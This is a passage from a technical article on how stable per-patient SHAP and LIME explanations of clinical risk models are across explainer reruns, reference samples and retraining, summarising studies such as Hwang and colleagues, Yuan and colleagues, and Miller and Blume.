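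In their published reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried object that group results can apply to individuals without full ergodicity. It can be enough to account for whatever makes people differ or change, which they call conditional equivalence. Subtracting each patient's own averages does this in the painkiller example. Randomisation can also do this, because it balances the unmeasured differences between the groups in a drug trial. The trial's result can then describe the effect within the average person, provided that effects are stable over time.

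Their objection is right and matters for clinical research, but it is of limited help to someone reading an attribution. Models such as eCARTv5, the ward warning score, learn from observational records. An effect for the average person can also be wrong for a particular one. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, yet a study that followed 30 individuals found that the relationship between cortisol and mood differed widely from person to person. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* documents published claims about group effects that describe only a minority of participants, and reports four experiments that rule out several kinds of measurement noise as the explanation.

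The two kinds of pattern are also likely to differ because they can have different causes. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, a study of people doing mental tasks over about half a year, describes differences between people as the accumulated result of a long history, and changes within a person as a more direct reflection of short-term processes. The same probably applies to many laboratory values. For example, creatinine may differ between two patients because one has had kidney disease for a decade, but it may rise in either of them within a week because of dehydration.

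### Models trained on one person's data

One response is to train a separate model for each person. Psychologists call such models idiographic, and models trained on many people nomothetic. The ranking from an idiographic model describes what accompanies changes in that person's condition, which is closer to what the patient wanted to know. However, one person may supply only a hundred records, which makes such a model hard to train.

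Ntekouli, Spanakis and colleagues (2022), in *Using Explainable Boosting Machine to Compare Idiographic and Nomothetic Approaches*, tested both approaches on surveys that people answered several times a day. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a reader can see each feature's contribution without a separate explanation method. In one dataset, the task was to predict whether each of 24 people would have drunk alcohol by the next survey. In the other, it was to predict whether each of 57 overweight people would next eat something healthy.

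Ntekouli and colleagues also tried a hybrid called knowledge distillation. They trained one shared model on everyone's data, then trained a model for each person to reproduce the shared model's probabilities for that person's records. For drinking, the median AUROC was 0.80 for the personal models, about 0.76 for the shared model and 0.79 for the hybrid. For eating, the personal models reached only about 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The shared model improved on them by 14% on average and the hybrid by 17%.

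None of the differences was statistically significant, so the results don't show whether a general model can replace personal ones. The comparison also covers only accuracy, and equally accurate models can rank features differently. Accuracy still matters when interpreting a ranking, because a model with an AUROC of 0.57 has learned little about the person, and its most important feature may not matter much. Each drinking model had about 73 training records, and the reported class balance suggests that only about eight of them came before a drink.

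In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (2026), Feng, Sun and colleagues compared feature importance between people. They predicted the severity of anxiety and depression symptoms using phone data collected from 215 Dartmouth College students between 2017 and 2022. For each participant, they calculated boosted trees' built-in importance scores for 35 features.

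| Feature | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sleep duration | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Time spent running | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Time in own dormitory | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The score for time on foot ranged from 0.02 to 0.98. Feng and colleagues conclude that feature importance varies from person to person and that models should be personalised.

Their test of personalisation only partly supports this. Giving neural networks the identity of the student behind each record raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts all four severity levels equally, by more than 0.3 in some cases. But the training data contained each student's earlier records and the test data contained the later ones. A network could therefore improve by learning that one student usually has severe symptoms and another usually has none, even if sleep affected both in the same way.

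### How much of the spread is noise?

Feng and colleagues had between 61 and 432 samples per student, but they do not compare the spread in importance with the spread expected by chance. Suppose the true correlation between sleep and symptoms were 0.3 for every student. By the formula above, 95% of students with 61 independent records would show a correlation between about 0.07 and 0.53. With 432 records, the range would shrink to between 0.21 and 0.39. Daily habits carry over from week to week, so real records are not fully independent and the ranges would be wider.

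Importance scores from trees are less stable than correlations, since a small change in the data can move a split from one feature to another. The lowest and highest values among 215 people are also extremes, which move further apart as the number of people grows. The score of 0.98 is a warning sign because these scores normally add up to 1, which leaves only 0.02 for the other 34 features. This could happen if a student's symptoms hardly changed, leaving the trees almost nothing to split on.

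One check would be to randomly assign all the records to 215 imaginary students, with the same numbers of records as the real ones, and repeat the analysis. Any spread among the imaginary students would be noise. If the values for sleep duration still ranged from 0.08 to 0.39, the original spread would not be evidence that students differ.

*Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* shows how misleading such noise can be in networks that link a person's symptoms when they are statistically related. In its thought experiment, everyone has the same five symptoms and the same ten links, and the analysis has a 50% chance of detecting each link, which earlier simulations suggest is realistic for about 50 records. The chance of detecting a given link in both of two people is 0.5 × 0.5, so on average their networks share only 25% of the possible links, and a clinician comparing them would wrongly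 see two very different patients. The chance that the two networks are identical is 0.5¹⁰, or less than 0.1%.

With a 90% chance of detecting each link, the average overlap rises to about 80%. The paper also simulated data from identical people to test the usual tools for finding individual differences, and concluded that many studies have too few records to support their claims. Comparing networks by eye was especially unreliable. Methods that analyse everyone together and estimate how much people vary did better but could also mislead.

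### People who do not fit the profile

A group pattern can also fail for some people even when nothing changes over time. Greene, Shen and colleagues (*Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, 2022) used brain scans to predict whether people scored high or low on 16 tests of memory, vocabulary and other abilities. The features measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. They used leave-one-subject-out validation, training on all participants but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for everyone.

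The models beat chance on 14 of the 16 tests but misclassified between 12% and 59% of participants, depending on the test and what people were doing in the scanner. When Greene and colleagues repeated the training 100 times with different subsets of participants, the models mostly misclassified the same people.

Those people tended to have scores that were unusual for their background. In the main sample, people with more education generally scored higher, and the models often misclassified low scorers with a lot of education and high scorers with little. Age, race and head movement in the scanner showed similar patterns, although the models received no direct information about race. The link with education reappeared in one of two public datasets, and the general pattern was similar in both. Greene and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned a typical profile of a high or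 low scorer. In most cases, brain activity was still related to the scores after adjustment for these background factors, so the models had also learned something beyond that profile.

Greene and colleagues also trained separate models on the people the first models had classified correctly and those they had misclassified. Brain connections that went with high scores in one group tended to go with low scores in the other. Reversing a model trained on one group gave 64% accuracy on the other group in one pair of datasets and 76% in another.

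This is weaker evidence than it looks that brains work differently in the two groups, because much of it follows from how the groups were formed. Selecting the people who contradict a trend will usually produce a group with the opposite trend. If the original model also works in a second dataset, the reversed model will be correct in that dataset for exactly the people the original gets wrong. The relationship with education and other background factors is better evidence, because the selection doesn't guarantee it. For a patient with an unusual background, an attribution can accurately describe how the model made its prediction and still be misleading about the patient.

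### Adding personal details to a shared model

Developers can also personalise a model by adding inputs such as age, sex or race. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects predictions and explanations. They judged each explanation by the features it ranks highest. Sufficiency measures whether the model gives the same prediction with only those features, and comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction changes without them.

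Cornelis and colleagues proved that extra inputs can leave accuracy unchanged while making explanations better, worse, or better for some groups and worse for others. In one of their examples, a model diagnoses pneumonia perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding the white cell count cannot improve its accuracy, but the model may then use both. Removing the X-ray findings would then harm the prediction less, because the white cell count can partly make up for them, so an explanation that ranks the X-ray findings first scores lower on comprehensiveness.

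The link is stronger when the outcome is a weighted sum of independent features plus noise and the models are the best possible. In that case, a change in accuracy for any group must come with a change in at least one of the two explanation measures for that group. Cornelis and colleagues leave open whether this holds more generally.

They tested the idea on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public hospital dataset. Neural networks predicted whether patients would stay longer than three days, with and without age group and race as inputs. They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along a path from a baseline to the patient's values. The table shows the change in percentage points after adding the two inputs, where positive numbers are improvements.

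| Group | Patients | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.6 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.4 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.2 | +5.6 | +0.7 |

Younger non-white patients got worse predictions but more comprehensive explanations, and older white patients got the reverse. Some of these changes are small in absolute terms, such as the loss of 2.2 points among 696 patients, which is about 15 extra errors.

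Cornelis and colleagues also calculated whether any statistical test could reliably detect a benefit of at least 0.2 percentage points for every group. For this task, even the best test would be wrong more than 40% of the time in the worst case, compared with 50% for guessing. The table therefore illustrates how accuracy and explanations can diverge, but we can't tell from it whether adding age and race helps every group.

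Predicting the exact length of stay gave firmer evidence. Predictions improved for all four groups, while comprehensiveness fell for both groups of patients over 45. The calculated minimum error for these two measures was below 5%, which avoids the problem with the yes-or-no prediction but doesn't guarantee a reliable test.

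## How much does a patient's explanation change when only the explanation is recomputed?

The differences between patients described so far are worth interpreting only if each patient's feature ranking stays the same when the explainer is rerun. If the trained model, the patient's record and the prediction are unchanged, any difference between two runs comes from the explainer alone and carries no information about the patient.

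### Where chance enters

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, chooses many of its feature combinations at random. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, give the example of a model with 15 features and a limit of 1,200 combinations. Kernel SHAP first runs the 30 combinations with only one feature known or only one missing, then the 210 with two known or two missing. It draws the other 960 at random from the 32,526 that remain, so a second run uses a different 960. When Kelodjou and colleagues explained one case from a dataset of bean measurements three times, the runs did not all select the same four features.

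With eight features there are only 254 combinations, so the software can run them all instead of sampling. Exact algorithms, such as the one for tree-based models, also avoid sampling. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) reduces the effect of sampling by pairing each sampled combination with the combination of all the features it leaves out.

The reference population is another source of chance. Running the model on every training patient is slow, so users usually draw a sample, and SHAP's documentation suggests 100 cases. In a linear model, where each attribution depends on the reference average, drawing *K* reference patients at random makes the attribution vary between draws with a standard deviation of

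$$\frac{|w_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where *wᵢ* is the coefficient and *σᵢ* is the feature's standard deviation among patients. Take the earlier patient who breathes 28 times a minute, whose respiratory rate has a coefficient of 0.1 and an attribution of 1.0. If *σ* is 5, the attribution varies by about 0.05 with 100 reference patients. Suppose that low blood pressure has an attribution of 0.95 for this patient and varies independently by the same amount. Blood pressure will then outrank respiratory rate in about 24% of runs. With 1,600 reference patients, that falls to about 0.2%. Both attributions are accurate to within a few percent even with 100 reference patients, but the gap between them is too small for a reliable ranking.

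LIME also generates new random variations in every run, so repeated runs can give the same patient different explanations. Both *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, point this out.

### Measuring the difference between two explanations

The table shows two invented runs for one patient, with attributions in percentage points of risk.

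| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory rate | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Systolic pressure | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Lactate | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Heart rate | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Age | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The distance between the two lists of attributions (the Euclidean or *ℓ*₂ distance) is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2+0.4^2+0.5^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.66$$

That is small compared with the leading attribution of about 8 points. But the third feature is lactate in run 1 and heart rate in run 2. The top-*k* Jaccard distance measures this kind of change. If *A* and *B* are the sets of the *k* highest-ranked features in the two runs, it is

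$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here the two top-3 sets share two features and contain four distinct features in total, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The distance between top-3 sets can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on how many of the three features change.

The Jaccard distance ignores order within the top three. Rank-biased overlap takes it into account by comparing the lists at every depth and giving more weight to the top:

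$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d$$

*A*ℓ is the share of the first ℓ features that the two lists have in common, *d* is the number of features, and *p* sets how quickly the weight declines. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance. With *p* = 1 − 1/*d*, the distance in this example is 0.04, because the lists differ at only one depth. If the top two features had swapped instead, this distance would be 0.20, while the top-3 Jaccard distance would be zero.

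Similarity measures based on the size of attributions can be high even when the ranking has changed. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.971 across 30 repeated SHAP runs for a model that predicts death in hospital from acute heart failure, where 1 means identical proportions between the attributions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues caution that a few features with large attributions may drive this score. The two runs in the table would score above 0.99 even though they rank different features third.

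### How often the top features change

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of rerun noise. Its main experiments use four tabular datasets, three on credit and income and one, Diabetes, that is clinical. Diabetes covers 392 women of Pima heritage, 79 of them in the test set.

Hwang and colleagues trained five kinds of model on each dataset, ranging from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They used separate random seeds for training and for drawing the 100 reference cases. To measure the explainer's share of the variation, they kept the trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, giving ten pairs of explanations per case.

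FT-Transformer had the highest rates of top-3 disagreement. The table gives its results with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn reference cases. Hwang and colleagues did not report the leading-feature figures for ACS Income.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-3 sets | Pairs with a different leading feature | Cases whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
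| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Diabetes, feature rankings differed between runs mostly below first place. The feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs ranked first in about 96–97% of individual runs, and the top-ranked feature differed between runs for nine of the 79 patients. On Give Me Some Credit, the feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in only 70% of runs.

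Hwang and colleagues present the top-3 figures as the share of comparisons that exceed a threshold, which is the lowest value in a randomised baseline. For distances, the baseline comes from pairs of explanations that randomly divide a fixed total among the features, with most of it going to the same few. For rankings, it comes from pairs that start in the same order and are then randomly swapped. A ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor *q*, between 0.3 and 0.5, for each pair of features that is out of order. For distances, the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model, which they call an illusion of stability.

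The contrast between distances and rankings comes partly from these thresholds. For Diabetes, the distance threshold is about 0.12, equivalent to one feature's attribution moving by 12 percentage points, and many changes that a clinician would notice are smaller than that. The ranking threshold is below 0.5, the smallest Jaccard distance that a changed top-3 set can have, so any change exceeds it. By the baseline's formula, two of its shuffled rankings would have different top-3 sets about 57% of the time even at *q* = 0.3, which is more often than the real explanations did. The 30% and 49% are therefore best read as plain frequencies, not as evidence that the explanations were worse than random shuffling. Even so, 30% is high for a clinician who reads only the top three features.

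Averages also hide large differences between cases. For one German Credit applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94, no two of the five runs gave the same top three features, and no feature reached the top three in more than three runs. The attribution for the credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. The median applicant in the same dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs.

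That applicant also shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on Give Me Some Credit the confident ones varied more for several kinds of model. This is probably because only 6.7% of people in that dataset defaulted. A confident prediction of 3%, for example, is close to the average, so the attributions add up to only a few percentage points. Split among ten features, they differ so little that noise can change their order. Hwang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it. The clinical evidence is limited because the comparison omitted FT-Transformer on Diabetes, and the other neural network made no confident predictions there.

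Clinical models often have many more features than these. Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-rhythm dataset, Arrhythmia, with 420 patients and 278 features. Two runs gave different top-3 sets in 78–84% of comparisons and different leading features in 34–38%. The limit of 1,024 combinations is very small for 278 features, and the software was set to give only ten features a nonzero attribution, which probably added to the instability. The result is a reason for caution about default-sized limits in models with many features, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of these settings.

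In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) estimated the sampling error of each attribution, rather than counting changes between runs, and tested whether a feature's lead was larger than chance could explain. In more than a quarter of the 30 German Credit cases they examined, they could not confirm the leading feature at a 5% error rate. In the median case, they could confirm only the top-ranked feature. The unconfirmed rankings may still be correct.

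### Using more reference patients

Hwang and colleagues also varied the size of the reference population, which helps separate the sources of noise. On Diabetes, where the software could run every feature combination, the disagreement disappeared when all 313 training patients served as the reference, so essentially all of it had come from the draw of reference patients. On German Credit, the neural networks still had top-3 disagreement of about 9–13% with the full training data, because 16 features have too many combinations to run within the budget. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number of reference cases from 100 to 1,600 reduced FT-Transformer's top-3 disagreement from 49% to 19%.

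Earlier clinical evidence supports the same conclusion. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-III intensive-care records to predict death. They explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions, repeating the analysis 100 times for each size of reference population. For each feature, they calculated the variance of the absolute attribution across the 100 repeats and summed it over all admissions.

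| Feature | 100 reference cases | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systolic pressure | 271.31 | 44.27 | 24.13 |
| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 |
| Temperature | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

By the formula for the linear model, using ten times as many reference cases should cut the variance to a tenth. In a neural network, the variance fell by a factor of 11 for systolic pressure and by factors of between 5 and 23 for the other features, so the formula gives roughly the right scale there too.

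The figures for systolic pressure, spread over 13,476 admissions, correspond to a typical variation between runs of about 0.14 with 100 reference cases and 0.04 with 1,000. The attributions are in units of probability, so 0.14 is surprisingly large for an outcome that occurred in 9% of admissions. A minority of very unstable cases may account for much of this variation. Absolute values could also hide some instability, since a feature that switched from raising the risk to lowering it by the same amount would appear unchanged.

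Yuan and colleagues then ranked the features for the whole group by their total absolute attributions. They split each ranking into quarters and compared the matching quarters of two repeats. The average Jaccard similarity, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.87 with 100 reference cases and 0.92 with 1,000. The exact order was less stable. They measured whether neighbouring features stayed next to each other in the same order, using a score borrowed from machine translation, and it was 0.43 with 100 reference cases and 0.64 with 1,000.

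The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important features. But part of this pattern comes from dividing the features into quarters, because a feature can move up or down out of a middle quarter but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

Group rankings should be steadier than those of individual patients because errors in individual attributions can cancel when averaged. In the earlier ten-patient example, the average age was 60, and age had an attribution of 0.60 for the older half and −0.60 for the younger half. If a random draw of reference patients has an average age of 61, these attributions become 0.54 and −0.66. Every patient's attribution has changed, but the mean absolute value is still 0.60.

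Yuan and colleagues did not compare patient-level rankings, so we can't tell from their results how much steadier the group ranking was. They also used only one dataset and one model. They advise using as large a reference population as possible, although computing time grows in proportion to its size. Even with 100 reference cases, one of Hwang and colleagues' runs over 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

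### Stable answers from a summarised reference population

An option that takes less computation is to summarise the training data. K-means clustering groups similar training cases and represents each group by a typical set of values, so 100 of these sets can stand in for thousands of people. Yuan and colleagues mention k-means as a way to make a small reference population more representative. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, it greatly reduced the variation between runs.

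But the stable attributions often differed from those computed with the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the full-data attributions was 0.026–0.051 with K-means, depending on the model, compared with 0.006–0.010 for random samples of the same size. With K-means, the top-3 set differed from the full-data one in 78–90% of comparisons. For the decision tree, it differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random samples. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks' outputs also differed slightly between the sampled and full-data runs.

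The K-means explanations may be calculated correctly, but they compare each case with a set of representatives, who need not match any real person, instead of with the whole cohort. Rerunning the software would not reveal this problem to someone who wanted a whole-cohort comparison, because the results are repeatable. Explanations based on random samples vary more, but that variation at least shows the user that the ranking is uncertain.

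### LIME on clinical data

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations vary on clinical data. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-III records to predict sepsis, then used LIME to explain its predictions for two randomly chosen patients 20 times each, with 1,000 random variations per run. The leading feature was the same in 37% of pairs of runs for one patient and 31% for the other.

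These figures probably overstate the clinical disagreement. The network used 25 measurements from each of 24 hours, and LIME treated them as 600 separate features. If two runs selected temperature in neighbouring hours, they would count as disagreeing, though a clinician would read them as the same finding. A thousand variations is also few for 600 features. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, two runs for one patient gave the same top feature in 61% of comparisons, but the top two features were always the same pair, and only their order changed.

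Explanations varied much less in a recent test outside medicine. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people from US census data, using 12 features. The median rank correlation between repeats (1 means the same order) was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, which used 5,000 variations. The median overlap between the sets of top three features was 100% for both explainers.

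Patel's results conflict less with Hwang and colleagues' than they seem to. Patel's repeats of Kernel SHAP changed the sampled feature combinations but apparently kept the same 40 reference people, so they left out variation from the choice of reference people, which mattered most on the Diabetes dataset. A median overlap of 100% also requires only that more than half of the comparisons match. The Give Me Some Credit dataset would have a median of 100%, even though the top-3 sets differed in 49% of its comparisons.

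### Recomputing compared with retraining

Hwang and colleagues also kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained each model with five different seeds. On the two small datasets, Diabetes and German Credit, retraining generally changed the explanations more than recomputing them did, though not for some kinds of model. On the two large datasets, recomputing changed them more. Hwang and colleagues note that this fits with models varying more when they have less training data.

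The balance between the explainer's contribution and that of retraining also depends on the size of the reference population, which the user chooses. On Diabetes, using all the training patients removed the explainer's contribution, but retrained models would still differ. On Give Me Some Credit, the explainer's contribution shrank considerably with 1,600 reference cases, so retraining might matter more there too.

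A hospital with a few hundred patients therefore cannot get a dependable ranking just by running the explainer more carefully. The retraining results probably also understate the problem, because only the seed changed between models, whereas a hospital that updates its model usually adds new patients to the training data as well.

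## How much does it change when the model is retrained?

Retraining a model can change both a patient's predicted risk and the explanation for it. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, so if retraining changes that difference, at least one SHAP value must also change.

### The predicted risk

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained several kinds of model 100 times each and applied every refit to the same 10,000 test patients. In some experiments, they drew a new random sample of 500 or 5,000 training patients for each refit. In others, they kept the same training patients and changed only the random seed. The data were partly simulated and partly from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, where the models predicted death within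 30 days.

Miller and Blume measured the width of each patient's risk range, which is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 100 predictions. They also measured the decision flip rate, the share of all pairs of refits that put the patient on different sides of a treatment threshold. If *m* of *B* refits put the patient above the threshold, the flip rate is

$$\frac{2m(B-m)}{B(B-1)}$$

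With 100 refits, ten dissenters produce a flip rate of 18%. The highest possible value is just over 50%, when the refits split evenly.

The table gives the results for simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, just below the threshold of about 53%. The logistic regression has six parameters (numbers that training adjusts) and the neural network has 33,841.

| What differed between refits | Training patients | Logistic regression: range | Flip rate | Neural network: range | Flip rate |
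| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training patients | 500 | 26 points | 30% | 49 points | 40% |
| Training patients | 5,000 | 8 points | 10% | 15 points | 16% |
| Seed only | 500 | 0 | 0 | 14 points | 6% |
| Seed only | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 points | 7% |

With 500 new training patients per refit, the two models had average accuracies of 73.4% and 73.0%, so a developer could not tell from the usual test results that one gave individual patients much less consistent risk estimates.

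Logistic regression has zeros in the table because its usual fitting procedure always finds the same coefficients for the same data. Miller and Blume also fitted it by stochastic gradient descent, which works through the patients in random batches. With the same 5,000 training patients each time, the range was about 10 points, slightly wider than the neural network's. Some of the instability therefore comes from the fitting procedure, not the model's complexity.

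Miller and Blume conclude that changing the random seed can matter about as much as changing the training patients. Their simulation results only partly support this. For the neural network in the table, with 500 training patients, changing only the seed produced a range 28% as wide as using new patients did. With 5,000 training patients, the range was 60% as wide.

The paper tabulates these widths only for the simulated patients and describes the GUSTO-I results in words and plots. Neural networks again varied more than logistic regression in every condition. High-risk patients had the widest ranges, but their classification rarely changed because their predictions were mostly far above the threshold of about 7%.

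A decision can therefore stay the same even when the predicted risk changes. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* describes a child with a predicted risk of 20%. Across refits, the child's predicted risk ranged from 10% to 30%, always above the 8% threshold for high risk. If the base value were, say, 5%, the features' contributions would add up to 5 percentage points at the lowest predicted risk and 25 at the highest.

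That study used the bootstrap, which lets developers check stability with only one dataset. They draw patients at random from the original data, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size. Some patients appear several times and others not at all. They then repeat the whole training procedure on many such samples. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) describes the results as a multiverse of models that the developers might have published if they had happened to recruit other patients. The paper recommends plotting every patient's predictions from all these models against the prediction from the original one.

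*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) defines four levels of stability, from the average predicted risk in the whole population to the predicted risk of each individual. A model can be stable on average but unstable for individual patients. For example, if a refit raises half the patients' predicted risks by 10 percentage points and lowers the other half's by 10, the average stays the same but every individual prediction changes. Riley and Collins found that instability is often considerable in models developed from small datasets, and that it shows up as predicted risks that don't match the observed rates in new patients.

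### Equal accuracy from different features

Two refits can also predict a similar risk for a patient but attribute it to different features. Many models can have nearly equal accuracy but work differently inside, which is called model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. Miller and Blume define the set of competing models as all those whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. A looser tolerance admits more models, and they can differ more.

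Correlated features are a common cause. Suppose a linear model predicts a severity score from two blood tests, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both, the attributions are simply the coefficients *w*₁ and *w*₂. The prediction depends on their sum, and the ranking depends on their difference. If the tests have correlation *ρ*, and the model is trained on *n* patients, the standard deviations of these two quantities across refits on new samples are roughly

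$$\text{SD}(w_1+w_2)=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1+\rho)}}\qquad \text{SD}(w_1-w_2)=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-\rho)}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the part of the score that the tests can't predict. Say *s* is 1, the true coefficients are 0.3 and 0.2, and there are 500 training patients. With a correlation of 0.9, the sum of 0.5 varies by only about 0.05, but the difference of 0.1 varies by 0.2. The weaker test then ranks first in about 31% of refits. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would rank first in about 6%. With the correlation at 0.9, getting down to 6% would take 5,000 patients.

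*Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021) found the same pattern in simulations of patients at risk of complications after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Across eight methods, correlation between features had little or no effect on predictive accuracy but made the choice of features less stable. When features are correlated, the paper advises against methods such as the lasso, a regression that drops features by setting their coefficients to zero.

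The random seed matters most when different models can fit the data equally well. A neural network starts from random parameters and improves them step by step, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. In a random forest, the seed determines which features are available at each split. If two features were exact duplicates, adding more patients could not show which one mattered, and the seed would determine how the forest divided importance between them.

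Multiplicity is especially visible in small samples with many features. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, analysed blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. They made 15 different training sets, used a random forest to choose the 50 most useful measurements in each, and trained a new model on those. The average AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.844 for models with 1,000 measurements, a difference well within the range expected by chance. But only 19 measurements were among the chosen 50 in at least half of the training sets, and only five in at least 80%. Any two training sets shared about three quarters of their people, so the measurements chosen from fully separate samples would probably have overlapped even less.

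### Models within an ensemble

An ensemble averages the predictions of many models, which makes the predicted risk steadier. In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) examined whether the models in an ensemble use the same features. They trained neural networks on bootstrap samples from GUSTO-I, the Framingham study of heart disease, and SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients.

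The Framingham models had only six features: age, sex, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. The two blood pressures ranked first and second by SHAP in one model, lower in others, and at the bottom in some. Systolic and diastolic pressure usually rise together, so the effect of correlation described above may explain these differences, though Matijevic and Yau did not test the cause.

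They regard this disagreement as a reason to prefer a single model, and propose a way to give it some of an ensemble's stability:

1. Draw 200 bootstrap samples of the training patients and train a network on each.
2. Train one final network on the original data, with a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the 200.

The final network minimises

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|\log f_m(x_i)-\log f_\theta(x_i)\bigr|$$

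*L*(*θ*) is the usual measure of how badly the network fits the *N* training patients, *f*θ(*xᵢ*) is its prediction for patient *i*, and *f*ₘ(*xᵢ*) is the prediction of bootstrap network *m*. Each training step uses *M* = 100 networks drawn from the 200. The setting *λ* controls the penalty's strength. Because the penalty compares logarithms, it is the same for predicting 2% instead of 1% as for predicting 40% instead of 20%.

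The table compares an ordinary network with the penalised one on test patients. The distance is the average gap between a patient's prediction and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks. A prediction counts as an outlier if it is further from that median than about 95% of the bootstrap predictions.

| Dataset | Patients | Distance, ordinary | Distance, penalised | Outliers, ordinary | Outliers, penalised |
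| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUSTO-I | 40,830 | 5.9 points | 1.9 points | 87% | 14% |
| Framingham | 4,434 | 8.8 points | 5.7 points | 55% | 21% |
| SUPPORT | 9,103 | 9.2 points | 7.1 points | 58% | 40% |

The penalty had no substantial effect on AUROC. Its main drawback is the computing time needed to train 200 extra networks, which the full ensemble also requires. The ensemble's predictions were still the most stable.

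If the ordinary network were one more draw from the same process as the bootstrap networks, about 5% of its predictions should be outliers on average, not 87%. One unlucky fit can shift the predictions for many patients at once, but such high outlier rates in all three clinical datasets suggest that the ordinary network differed systematically from the others. Part of the penalty's apparent benefit may come from removing that difference.

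The evidence about explanations is weaker. Matijevic and Yau pooled the SHAP values of all patients and features and found a rank correlation between the ordinary and penalised networks of 0.862 for GUSTO-I, 0.923 for Framingham and 0.529 for SUPPORT. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the first two, 0.894 and 0.965.) These correlations measure how far the penalty changed the explanations, not whether a second penalised network, trained on other patients, would give a patient the same explanation. The penalty acts only on predictions, so two penalised networks could still predict the same risk from different features.

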